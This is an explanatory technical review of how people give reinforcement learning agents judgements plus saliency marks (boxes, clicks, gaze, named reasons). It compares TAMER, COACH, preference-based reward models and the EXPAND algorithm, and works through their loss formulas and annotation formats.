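# Saliency and Explanation Feedback from Humans for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents

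## Evaluative feedback and what an explanation adds to it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning adds a person who watches the agent and guides it, usually by judging whether an action was good or bad or by choosing the better of two examples of behaviour. Saliency feedback, or explanation feedback, also asks that person to mark what the judgement is based on, for example by drawing a box around the object that made the action wrong. Here the person explains a judgement to the agent, the reverse of "explainable AI", in which a program explains its output to a user. Researchers hope that such marks will let agents learn from fewer judgements and less practice, and teach them to act on what matters in a scene instead of on incidental details.

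### States, actions and Q-values

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) uses a driving agent that has to brake at a stop sign as its motivating example. At each moment the agent receives a state, here the last few camera images, and picks an action from a fixed list, such as braking or accelerating. The environment returns a reward, a number that might be slightly positive for progress along the road and strongly negative for running the sign. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting slightly less than earlier ones.

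A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Suppose that twenty metres before the sign, braking has a Q-value of 3 and accelerating has a Q-value of −8. Accelerating makes a little progress immediately, but the later penalty outweighs it. An agent with accurate Q-values can act without planning by taking the action with the highest Q-value. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the Q-value of the action the agent currently ranks best, so braking has an advantage of 0 and accelerating has an advantage of −11.

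Q-learning finds these numbers by repeated correction. After each step the agent moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

the reward $r$ it has just received plus the value of the best action in the next state $s'$, scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In deep Q-learning a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN, computes the Q-values directly from the images. The weak point is that news of a penalty travels backwards through these corrections one step at a time. If the penalty comes long after the mistake, the agent may have to make the mistake very often before its estimate for the early action changes.

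### Judging actions: TAMER, COACH and DQN-TAMER

A person who understands the task can object to the acceleration while it is happening. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, used this kind of immediate feedback in a learning method called TAMER. The trainer watches the agent and sends positive or negative signals. Using these signals as labels, the agent fits a model, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, by ordinary supervised learning to predict the signal for any action in any state. It then takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER uses no reward from the environment and does not look ahead, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken the long-term effects into account.

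TAMER at first worked only with compact descriptions of the state. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended it to raw pixels with a deep network. Because people take time to react, the method credited each signal to whatever the agent was doing between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. After fifteen minutes of human feedback, the agent played the Atari game Bowling better than people do. Deep reinforcement learning without a human typically needed tens of millions of video frames to learn such games.

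TAMER assumes that a trainer's feedback on an action does not depend on the agent's recent behavior. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested that assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that it did not hold in their experiment. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells. The dog's moves were scripted so that every participant saw the same mediocre route in the last round, after seeing the dog do worse, the same or better in earlier rounds. On a scale from −50 to 50, the first step of that route received an average of 9.8 from participants who had seen the dog behave badly, −18.3 from those who had already seen the mediocre route, and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route.

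MacGlashan and colleagues drew on this to develop COACH, an algorithm that treats feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's current average behaviour in that state. (For an agent that always takes its top-ranked action, this is the advantage as defined above.) Feedback directly raises or lowers the action's probability, and the trainer can praise a behaviour less as the agent adopts it, without causing the agent to unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a physical robot five behaviours. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that, despite its apparent guarantees, COACH can behave sub-optimally under three plausible kinds of feedback, including the kind it was built for. The paper also proved convergence for a modified version.

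Where a usable environment reward exists, there is no reason to throw it away. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, train a Q-network on the reward and a TAMER model on the feedback, and let the agent choose the action that maximises

$$\alpha_q \hat{Q}(s,a) + \alpha_h \hat{H}(s,a).$$

The weight $\alpha_h$ shrinks towards zero during training, so human feedback guides early exploration and the environment's reward determines the final policy. In their maze and taxi experiments, the feedback came from a simulated trainer, a program that approved any move that brought the agent closer to the target and disapproved of the rest, with random delays and omissions to imitate a person. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) argues that human feedback leans towards the positive, depends on the agent's current policy and drifts over time, none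 of which a distance rule reproduces. The experiments show that the combination copes with late and missing signals, but not how it copes with a real person's standards.

### Comparing behaviour: preferences and reward models

Instead of judging single actions, a person can compare two stretches of behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. From the answers they trained a reward model, a network $\hat{r}$ that assigns a reward to each step, and the agent then learned from the predicted rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise comparisons. If $R(A)$ is the sum of predicted rewards over clip $A$, the probability that a person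 prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. If the sums are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred. If $A$'s sum is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Training adjusts $\hat{r}$ to minimize the cross-entropy loss between these probabilities and the recorded choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

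Their agents learned simulated robot movements and Atari games from 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time, with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The formula is still commonly used. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), for instance, applies it to pairs of driving trajectories. It assumes that human mistakes become rarer as the gap in quality widens, and *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, warns that reward inference can suffer when real people err in other, more systematic ways.

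### Why a bare judgement is ambiguous

Suppose the driving agent's camera image shows a stop sign, a parked van and a billboard. The agent accelerates and the trainer presses "bad". The trainer's reason could have been the sign, the van, the billboard or any combination of them, which makes seven possibilities. If the trainer also draws a box around only the stop sign, one possibility is left.

That count relies on a strict reading of the box, in which the trainer marked everything that mattered and the unmarked van and billboard are irrelevant. On a looser reading, the box means only that the sign mattered, perhaps along with other things, and four of the seven candidates remain: the sign alone, the sign with the van, the sign with the billboard, and all three. Much of the information in a mark therefore comes from what the trainer left unmarked. If the trainer forgets to mark a relevant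 object, an agent that uses the strict reading will wrongly treat that object as irrelevant. The gap between the two readings grows with the number of objects. Ten objects allow 1,023 combinations, and a single box leaves 1 under the strict reading and 512 under the looser one.

Further judgements can also rule out candidate reasons, but only when the objects sometimes appear separately. If the agent drives past a billboard with no stop sign and is told "good", that is evidence against the billboard as a reason to brake. If stop signs and billboards always appear together in the training scenes, no number of "good" and "bad" judgements can show which one the agent should brake for. An agent that brakes for billboards then has a perfect record in training but runs the first stop sign that has no billboard beside it. The billboard is a shortcut, a feature that is associated with success in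 training but that the task does not depend on.

Preferences are even more ambiguous. If someone prefers the clip in which the car stops, that choice indicates only that the clip has the higher total reward, not which moment or what in the image made the difference. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey and taxonomy, calls pairwise comparison "just a very limited way to provide feedback". Finer labels can resolve some of this ambiguity without any marks on the image. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) lets the trainer judge the state separately from the action, so that a sensible move in a hopeless position need not count as a bad one. Marks leave some ambiguity too, since a box around the stop sign does not show the agent which of the remaining actions was right.

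Knox and Stone thought that trainers would sometimes know that an agent had done well or badly without being able to work out exactly why, and they saw it as an advantage of simple feedback that trainers need not give a reason. Guan and colleagues in effect reply that pointing takes little expertise, since a person who could not name the correct steering angle can still say which objects mattered. Both seem right about different cases, since a trainer can easily point at a stop sign, but no single part of the picture shows that a car is going too fast for a bend.

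### Marks, saliency maps and two kinds of efficiency

Human marks show what a person based a judgement on. They can be boxes, clicks, objects, features of the state or moments in a trajectory. A model saliency map is a computed estimate of how much each part of the input affects a network's output. One common method takes the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in that pixel. Both can appear as bright patches over an image, but human marks are evidence about the task, while a saliency map is evidence about the network. For the agent that brakes at billboards, the human marks would cover the sign and a faithful saliency map would highlight the billboard.

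Claims that marks speed up learning can also refer to two different measures. Environment sample efficiency is how few interactions with the environment an agent needs to reach a given score, and feedback sample efficiency is how few human judgements it needs. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons on a tiny fraction of the agent's experience, but Warnell and colleagues estimate that Christiano's method needs on the order of 10 million simulated steps, against a few thousand for Deep TAMER on Bowling. Neither measure includes the trainer's time. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) points out that even when a method needs few preferences, each may take more effort to give, because someone has to watch two clips. A judgement that comes with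 boxes may also take more effort than a judgement alone.

### Where the idea came from

From early on, trainers wanted to say more than "good" and "bad." *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) found in a user study that people used the reward signal to steer the agent's next actions as well as to comment on its past ones. Thomaz and Breazeal then added a way for trainers to give this guidance, including by pointing out the object that a reward concerned, and a second user study showed significantly better learning. The agent lived in a virtual kitchen whose software already listed the objects, so a click on one was unambiguous, but an agent that sees only pixels has no such list.

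The technique for pixels came from supervised learning, where the aim was to keep classifiers from exploiting shortcuts. Researchers had been collecting "annotator rationales", the evidence an annotator relied on for a label, since at least 2007. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put such knowledge into the training of neural networks in general. Their annotations mark the inputs that should not matter, and they add to the usual classification loss the penalty

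$$\lambda \sum_{n,d} \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2,$$

in which $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ of example $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The derivative is a model saliency map, so the network pays for being sensitive wherever the annotation rules sensitivity out.

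Two of their experiments illustrate the ambiguity problem. In the first, small coloured images could be sorted correctly by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead, and 50 marked examples, 0.2% of the data, were enough if every training batch included some of them. In the second, each handwritten digit had a grey patch in one corner whose shade indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, compared with 98% and 96% without the patches. The penalty overcame this problem. The researchers had created both shortcuts themselves, so they knew exactly what to mark, which an annotator looking at a street scene would not.

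In explanatory interactive learning, set out in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), the classifier explains its prediction when it asks for a label, and the user can correct the explanation along with the label. According to Guan and colleagues, that work also fed the corrections back as altered training data, but only for classification with low-dimensional inputs.

Learning from human explanations is harder in reinforcement learning than in image classification. A classifier has a fixed set of images with a correct answer for each, while an agent produces its own images as it acts, revises its Q-values throughout training and gets a human verdict on only a few of its choices. Guan and colleagues' method, EXPAND, trains the agent to disregard changes in the regions a person left unmarked. They presented a first version at a workshop in 2020 and the full paper at NeurIPS in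 2021, and they describe it as the first use of human visual explanations in human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning. This claim should be read narrowly, because Thomaz and Breazeal's trainers had pointed at objects fifteen years earlier and other groups had used recordings of people's gaze to help agents imitate them. EXPAND was new in giving a deep reinforcement learning agent a verdict and a marked image together while it was still learning.

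## What people are asked to mark, and how the marks are collected

An interface must turn a mark into numbers before an agent can learn from it, and the choice of numbers limits what the agent can learn. A trainer who draws a box around a stop sign may think that the sign matters far more than the car ahead and that it is a reason to brake, but the usual format for a box records neither the sign's relative importance nor the action it supports.

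### Boxes drawn on a frame

Guan and colleagues built EXPAND's interface as a video player. Every few episodes (an episode is one run of the task from start to finish), it replays some of the agent's recent behaviour. The trainer can pause, step one frame forwards or backwards, and change the frame rate. The screen shows the agent's current action in one half and the frame in the other. The trainer presses A to judge the action good, S to judge it bad, or D to give no feedback. To explain a judgement, the trainer drags a box around each thing in the frame that mattered. Other buttons clear the boxes or save the feedback.

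Each judgement becomes a record with five parts,

$$h_t = (x^h_t,\; b^h_t,\; x_t,\; a_t,\; s_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the image, $a_t$ is the action the agent took, and $s_t$ is the state, which consists of that image and the three before it. The verdict $b^h_t$ is 1 for good and −1 for bad, and $x^h_t$ is the list of boxes. Each box lists the coordinates of its top left corner, its width and its height, so (40, 22, 10, 12) is a box ten pixels wide and twelve pixels high. For training, the boxes become a mask, a grid the size of the image that shows which pixels are inside a box.

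All marked pixels count equally in such a mask. In Pong, where Guan and colleagues' hand-written rules mark the ball and both paddles, the ball counts no more than the opponent's paddle or the background in the corners of the boxes. Because the record includes the agent's action, it links the boxes to a judgement of that action. But the boxes do not distinguish things to approach from things to avoid, so a key the agent should fetch and a monster it should flee get the same kind of box.

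Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, proposed standard formats for five kinds of feedback, along with a web platform on which many annotators can work at once. They define visual feedback as a pair,

$$(\sigma,\; y_{\text{visual}}), \qquad y_{\text{visual}} = \{\text{Box}_1, \ldots, \text{Box}_m\},$$

where $\sigma$ is a segment, a short stretch of the agent's behaviour. Each box consists of the coordinates of two opposite corners, so the example above becomes (40, 22, 50, 34). The platform can save the boxes in the PASCAL VOC format, which is common in object detection.

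The boxes are geometrically equivalent to EXPAND's, but the pair has no field for a judgement. A box in this format means that an object matters for the task, whereas in EXPAND it gives the reason for a particular judgement. An annotator could rate the segment separately, but Yuan and colleagues leave combining feedback types to future work. Their main definition applies a set of boxes to a whole segment, but their appendix applies it to a single state, an inconsistency that matters a great deal in a fast game. Their large-scale experiments use only comparisons, with smaller tests of two other types, so they offer little evidence on how well the visual format works in practice.

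### Objects proposed by a detector

Drawing boxes frame by frame is slow, so EXPAND also uses an object detector and a tracker that follows the detected objects from one frame to the next. In the racing game Enduro, the program highlights all the lanes and cars, and the trainer deselects the irrelevant ones. The trainer can still add a box around anything the detector missed. Guan and colleagues report about 2,000 marked judgements per half hour, which would be hard to match by drawing every box by hand. Yuan and colleagues' platform offers the same shortcut, using a detector made for Atari games.

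Deselecting still produces boxes, but objects now stay in the mask unless the trainer removes them. Forgetting an object therefore leaves in a distraction, whereas forgetting one when drawing boxes leaves out something relevant. For an agent that only learns to ignore unmarked regions, a leftover distraction is the milder error, because the agent can still learn from rewards that the object does not matter.

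Selecting by object also encourages people to decide once, for the whole game, which kinds of object matter. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the detector frames people, a key, monsters and ladders, and the annotator is asked to remove "interference targets like ladders". Guan and colleagues' rules for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with the same kinds of object, can mark a ladder as relevant when the agent is close to it. This seems better, because a ladder matters only when the agent needs to climb it.

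### Copying a mark to earlier frames

Like Deep TAMER, EXPAND allows for the trainer's reaction time. It applies each judgement and its boxes to all the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds before the feedback, which also produces more training data. If the replay runs at 20 frames per second, this 1.8-second window holds 36 frames.

Guan and colleagues explicitly assume that the same regions or objects matter throughout the window. A tracker can keep a box on a moving car, but it cannot detect that a different car has become the important one.

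*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of people playing Atari games in front of an eye tracker, includes an example of how fast this can happen. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across several lanes of traffic. One player was looking at a red car, and 205 milliseconds later a pink car hit the chicken, too soon for the player to look across and respond. Suppose a trainer watches a replay, presses "bad" 0.3 seconds after the collision and boxes the pink car. EXPAND's window would then run from 1.7 seconds before the collision to 0.1 seconds after it. The chicken may have been dodging other cars for part of that time, and the copied mask would treat those cars as irrelevant. The "bad" would also apply to every action in the window, including the sensible ones.

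Slowing the replay reduces the problem, because the window depends on when the frames appear on the trainer's screen. At 5 frames per second, it covers 9 frames instead of 36. It is therefore likely to include fewer wrong frames, but each judgement also yields less data.

Zhang and colleagues faced the same delay with players' actions. They put human reaction time at 250 to 300 milliseconds. In their Breakout example, at the normal 60 frames per second, the player's response to one frame arrived 17 frames later. They solved this by pausing the game at every frame until the player pressed a key, or running it at 20 frames per second while the player held a key down. An EXPAND trainer could get a similar effect by stepping through the replay and marking frames one at a time, but this would take much longer.

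### Clicks widened into spots

Liang, Thomason and Bıyık (2024), in *ViSaRL*, used a simpler tool for robot tasks. The annotator looks at a still image and clicks on whatever is relevant to the task, such as a drawer handle and the robot's gripper. Around each click the tool places a Gaussian, a round spot that is brightest in the middle and fades outwards. Its width parameter, $\sigma$, is 10 pixels on an image of 256 by 256. If the centre of the spot has the value 1, a pixel at distance $d$ from the click has the value

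$$e^{-d^2/(2 \cdot 10^2)},$$

which is 0.61 at 10 pixels, 0.14 at 20 and 0.01 at 30. The result is a map with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel instead of a list of boxes.

A click is quicker than a box because the annotator doesn't have to find the edges of the object. Instead, the tool marks an area of fixed width around the click, whether the object is a small handle or a large gripper. The shading in this area shows only distance from the click, but a reader could mistake it for importance. The rim of a handle may matter as much as its middle.

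Annotators mark randomly chosen frames before reinforcement learning begins, so they have no action to judge. Their clicks show what matters for opening the drawer, not why a particular movement was wrong. They need to mark very few frames (ten per task on the real robot) because a network learns to predict the marks on all the others.

An earlier kind of tool divided the image into small patches of similar pixels and asked people to click on the relevant ones. Liang and colleagues say that its designers first had to check the patches by hand and join those that belonged to the same object. They concede that their own tool could become tedious for video or more complex scenes, and suggest marking areas or tracking the user's eyes instead.

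### Named features

Annotators can't point at reasons such as speed or smoothness in an image, so they need a list of named reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare two clips and attach one or more reason labels to their choice. The entry $c_{i,k}$ is 1 if the annotator selected reason $k$ for comparison $i$ and 0 if not. With four reasons on the list, selecting the first and third gives (1, 0, 1, 0). This format doesn't rank the selected reasons or show when in the clip they applied.

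In attribute feedback, another of Yuan and colleagues' five types, the annotator compares two clips on a list of attributes. For each attribute, they pick the clip that shows more of it or call the two equal. The attributes for a simulated walking robot are speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and "humanness". More is not necessarily better; a "stronger" score for leg preference just means that the robot favours its left leg. These labels record which clip was faster, but not whether speed mattered to the annotator. Ticking "speed" as a reason shows that it did, but not whether faster or slower was better.

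Metz and colleagues sort human feedback along nine dimensions. On one of these, "content level", all these marks count as feature-level feedback, which concerns only some of the features that make up a state or an action. Instance-level feedback concerns whole states, actions or stretches of behaviour, and includes both "good"/"bad" judgements and preferences. Meta-level feedback concerns the circumstances, for instance that poor eyesight makes it hard for someone to tell small objects apart. Metz and colleagues group feature-level feedback under "descriptive" feedback, which people give alongside some other kind. That fits EXPAND well, since a box around a stop sign can't serve as a reward until someone adds a judgement of the agent's behaviour.

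### Moments in a trajectory

Annotators can also mark moments instead of regions. For keypoint feedback, Yuan and colleagues have them watch a clip and label the important frames. This produces a list of timesteps $\{t_1, \ldots, t_n\}$ that the agent can later use as subgoals. In one example, an agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door, and those two events are the keypoints. The list contains only the times of the events, not the objects involved or whether each event was good or bad.

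What people mark depends heavily on the instructions. Yuan and colleagues asked annotators to mark "key movements, turns, and other dynamics" in clips of an agent in a maze. Their general definition of a keypoint also mentions the appearance of a person and camera switches, which have no obvious counterpart in a maze. Two careful annotators could easily follow these instructions and mark different frames.

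*PREDILECT* (2024) marks stretches of time, called highlights, without asking people to find them. It links a person's comment about the behaviour to a measurable feature, such as the distance to humans in metres. It then searches the segment for the stretch where that feature is highest or lowest, and stores it as a positive or negative highlight according to the sentiment of the comment. For example, if someone complained that a robot came too close to a bystander, the stretch where the distance was smallest would be stored as a negative highlight. Boxes and keypoints lack this positive or negative label. However, all highlights have the same length, and the moment when a feature peaks may not be the one the person had in mind.

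### Gaze

Eye trackers record where people look while they do something else, so gaze data require no deliberate marking. Zhang and colleagues recorded the gaze of four amateur players 1,000 times per second during a total of 117 hours of play across 20 Atari games. This produced 328 million usable gaze samples, about 41 for every action. The data for each frame include a list of gaze positions, the player's key press and the time the player took to decide. To turn the positions into a map, researchers usually blur each fixation, a point where the eye rests, with a Gaussian. Its width parameter is one degree of visual angle, which was about 2% of the screen's width in this set-up.

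This map resembles the one from the click tool, but it shows only what the person looked at, whereas a click expresses their opinion about what matters. The gaze map can include things they checked and dismissed, and miss things they saw from the corner of an eye. In the Freeway example, a gaze map from just before the collision would highlight the red car, while a trainer looking back would surely box the pink one. Players are also choosing their own actions, so their gaze is not feedback on an agent's behavior.

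Metz and colleagues treat gaze as unintentional feedback. They classify its content level less consistently, citing two gaze studies as examples of feature-level feedback but listing gaze at the instance level in their table of feedback types.

Gaze has an order and a duration, which clicks and boxes lack. In the game Frostbite, one player needed a single fixation and 217 milliseconds to decide in a simple position, but a series of eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds in a complicated one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long decisions may mark states where the stakes are high or the player has to plan. Liang and colleagues could not use models that predict the next fixation from the previous ones, because their click data had no such sequence.

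*Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the last gaze position for each frame of six games from the dataset and combines these positions over time into a single attention map. Combining more frames captures more of what the player took in, but also more objects that are no longer relevant.

Players don't have to annotate anything, but recording their gaze requires special equipment and care. Zhang and colleagues calibrated the eye tracker on 16 points before every trial, and players had to rest for at least 15 minutes after each 15 minutes of play. The average error at the end of a trial was 0.4 degrees, less than 1% of the screen size. They considered this accuracy critical because many of the objects that matter in Atari games are small.

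## Training the agent to ignore unmarked regions: the EXPAND algorithm

EXPAND trains a single deep Q-network on the environment's reward and on a person's feedback, which consists of "good" or "bad" judgements of actions and boxes around the relevant parts of the image. A "good" moves the judged action towards the top of the agent's ranking, and a "bad" moves it off the top. To use the boxes, the program makes copies of the image with everything outside them blurred. It applies the person's judgement to these copies too, and penalises the network if the blur changes its Q-values. If the driving agent brakes because of a billboard outside the boxes, blurring the billboard should change the Q-values, and the penalty then weakens the billboard's influence.

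Ross and colleagues penalised a classifier's model saliency map directly. Guan and colleagues alter the data instead, because they consider existing ways of adding saliency information to supervised learning unsuitable for deep reinforcement learning, where training is less stable.

### The training loop

*Explanation Augmented Feedback in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the EXPAND paper, describes a loop with two data buffers. The replay buffer holds the agent's own experience, and the feedback buffer holds the trainer's judgements and boxes.

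1. At every step the agent observes the state, picks an action, and saves the state, action, reward and next state in the replay buffer.
2. At every fourth step the program draws 64 of these records and uses them for an ordinary deep Q-learning update.
3. It then draws 64 judgements from the feedback buffer and updates the same network a second time.
4. After every fourth episode it shows the trainer the latest episode and saves the new judgements and boxes in the feedback buffer.

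The ordinary update reduces the squared error

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\bar\theta) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\bar\theta$ for those of a target network, a copy that changes more slowly and so keeps the target steady. In the experiments the target adds up the next five rewards instead of one, which carries news of a penalty backwards faster.

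Judgements stay in the feedback buffer, which has room for 50,000, so the network learns from each one many times. If the buffer holds 640 judgements, the program draws each of them once every ten updates on average, or once every 40 steps of play. This makes good use of a trainer's time, but the network also learns repeatedly from any mistaken judgement.

The agent explores by sometimes picking an action at random. In the Atari games, the probability of a random move starts at 100% and is multiplied by 0.9 after each episode, so it is about 73% in the fourth episode, the first one the trainer sees. The early judgements are therefore mostly about random moves. This does no harm in EXPAND because the algorithm treats a judgement as a fact about the action itself.

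Unlike DQN-TAMER, EXPAND doesn't need a separate model of the trainer's feedback, because the feedback changes the Q-values directly. It also doesn't phase out the human's influence during training, because the weights on its feedback losses are constant.

### From a judgement to a loss

EXPAND builds on the advantage defined earlier:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q(s,a').$$

An action's advantage is 0 if the agent ranks it highest and negative otherwise. Guan and colleagues interpret the advantage as the agent's estimate of whether the action is the best available, and the trainer's "good" or "bad" as a judgement on the same question. The advantage loss penalises disagreement between the two.

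In an invented game, the agent moves a basket to catch a falling apple while a bird crosses the background. In one state, the Q-values are 1.00 for moving left, 0.90 for staying put and 0.70 for moving right, so the agent would move left.

Suppose the trainer judges "right" to be good. EXPAND takes this to mean that "right" is the best action and should have an advantage of 0. Its advantage is now −0.30. The loss is the distance between the two,

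$$L_{\text{good}} = |0 - A(s,a)| = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a),$$

which comes to 1.00 − 0.70 = 0.30. Training can reduce it by raising the value of "right" or lowering the value of "left", and the update does both, although the trainer never judged "left". Once "right" reaches the top, the loss is zero and the judgement has no further effect.

A "bad" gives the network less to aim at. The advantage should be negative, but nothing in the judgement shows how negative. EXPAND borrows an idea from large-margin classification and asks for the bad action to be at least $l_m = 0.05$ below the best of the others. If the bad action is currently on top, the loss is

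$$L_{\text{bad}} = Q(s,a) - \left(\max_{a' \neq a} Q(s,a') - l_m\right),$$

and if it is not on top, the loss is zero. Suppose the trainer judges "left" to be bad. The best alternative is "stay" at 0.90, so "left" should be no higher than 0.85, and the loss is 1.00 − 0.85 = 0.15.

As printed, this formula does not keep the margin. Suppose training brings "left" down to 0.899 while "stay" is at 0.900. "Left" is no longer on top, so the loss is zero, although the gap is 0.001 instead of 0.05. To hold the margin, the formula would have to be

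$$\max\left(0,\; Q(s,a) - \max_{a' \neq a} Q(s,a') + l_m\right),$$

which gives 0.049 in this case and only reaches zero when the gap is 0.05.

The margin in the printed formula has no effect on learning, because training follows the slope of the loss and adding a constant 0.05 doesn't change that slope. It only makes the reported loss larger while the bad action has the highest Q-value. The program may well use the version that enforces the margin. If it uses the printed formula, a small change from the next reward update can give "left" the highest Q-value again, and training on the stored judgement then has to lower it again.

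### How this reading of feedback differs from COACH's

Because COACH measures an action against the agent's average behaviour, its advantage can be positive, whereas EXPAND's is never above 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep networks, puts the trainer's feedback directly in the place of the advantage, so that each signal changes the policy in the direction

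$$f_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient is the change that would make the action $a_t$ more probable, and the feedback $f_t$ is 1, 0 or −1. Praise raises the action's probability no matter how high it already is, so the trainer has to stop praising once the agent has learned the action. In EXPAND, a "good" label stops having an effect once the action ranks highest, and the program can safely reuse the label whenever the action no longer ranks highest.

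The two algorithms are also designed for different kinds of feedback from the trainer. MacGlashan and colleagues considered a state with a bad, a middling and a best action. The middling action has a positive advantage in COACH's sense and deserves praise while the agent nearly always takes the bad action, but it has a negative advantage and deserves criticism once the agent nearly always takes the best one. A trainer can lead an agent to the right behaviour in stages by changing the feedback in this way.

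In the basket game, such a trainer might praise "stay" as an improvement on "left" and later criticise it because "right" is better. EXPAND would treat the early praise as marking "stay" the best action, and would train the network to rank it above "right". The later criticism would leave two contradictory judgements of "stay" in the feedback buffer. Training on the "bad" judgement would lower "stay" whenever it ranked first, and training on the "good" one would raise it whenever it didn't.

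Guan and colleagues treat feedback as direct advice on which action to prefer, regardless of the agent's current policy, as an older method called Advice does. They chose this interpretation because it suits Q-learning, which learns from stored experience collected under earlier policies. COACH treats feedback as a comment on the policy the trainer was watching, so the feedback goes out of date as the agent improves.

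The virtual-dog experiment, though, gives COACH's interpretation better support as a description of real people. MacGlashan and colleagues told participants in advance how well trained the dog was, which may have encouraged comparisons with its past behaviour. But EXPAND's trainers also watch the agent get better from one replay to the next, so some will probably start to judge "stay" more strictly as it improves.

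### Blurring what the trainer left unmarked

EXPAND uses the boxes to make extra training images in which the marked regions keep their original pixels and the rest is blurred. This is called context-aware augmentation. Ordinary augmentation crops or blurs the whole frame, which could erase the apple in the basket game.

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The filter size is the width of the square it averages over, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. The NeurIPS paper gives the blurred image as

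$$\phi(x, M) = x \odot (1 - M) + G(x, \sigma_G) \odot M,$$

where $G(x, \sigma_G)$ is a blurred version of the whole image $x$ and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is 1 inside the trainer's boxes and 0 outside. Read literally, the formula keeps the original pixels outside the boxes and blurs the inside, so the network would learn to ignore the apple and the basket.

The shorter workshop version of the early paper, by Guan, Verma and Kambhampati (2020), shows what they intended. There the mask $M$ produces images with blurred relevant regions, and the inverse mask $\neg M$ produces images with blurred irrelevant regions. The losses use only images of the latter kind, so the working formula is

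$$x \odot M + G(x, \sigma_G) \odot (1 - M).$$

The slip probably comes from the formula's source. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) used the same expression to compute model saliency maps, with a mask that marks the place to blur. They blurred a small round spot in a frame, measured how much the agent's output changed, and repeated this across the image. A large change meant that the agent was relying on what was in that spot. In EXPAND, a person indicates which regions should not matter, and the network is trained until blurring them makes no difference. Guan and colleagues therefore describe their penalty as "an inverse of perturbation-based Explainable RL".

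Blurring the unmarked regions mostly removes detail without adding any, whereas replacing them with a plain colour adds new information to the picture. Greydanus and colleagues point out that a constant colour introduces unwanted colour and edges, and that a grey square might make a classifier more confident that the image shows an elephant. In the basket game, a dark square with sharp edges could resemble an obstacle, so the agent might reasonably change its Q-values and be penalised for it.

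EXPAND makes five blurred copies of every judged state. Three use a filter 5 pixels wide, with $\sigma$ set to 2, 5 and 10, and the other two use a filter 11 pixels wide, with $\sigma$ set to 5 and 10. Two of the copies are very similar, because the 5-pixel filters with a $\sigma$ of 5 and 10 both come close to a plain average of the same 25 pixels. A pixel two steps to the side gets 92% of the central pixel's weight when $\sigma$ is 5, and 98% when it is 10. This similarity may partly explain why twelve copies, made with similar filters, brought only slight gains over five.

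Blur also hides small objects much better than large ones. A single bright pixel on a dark background keeps roughly 4% to 6% of its contrast under the smaller filters and about 1% under the larger ones, so a distant bird practically disappears. A plain patch 20 pixels wide gets softer edges, but its middle doesn't change. If the billboard beside the stop sign takes up a large part of the frame, an agent that brakes for any big bright shape on the right can keep doing so with little penalty.

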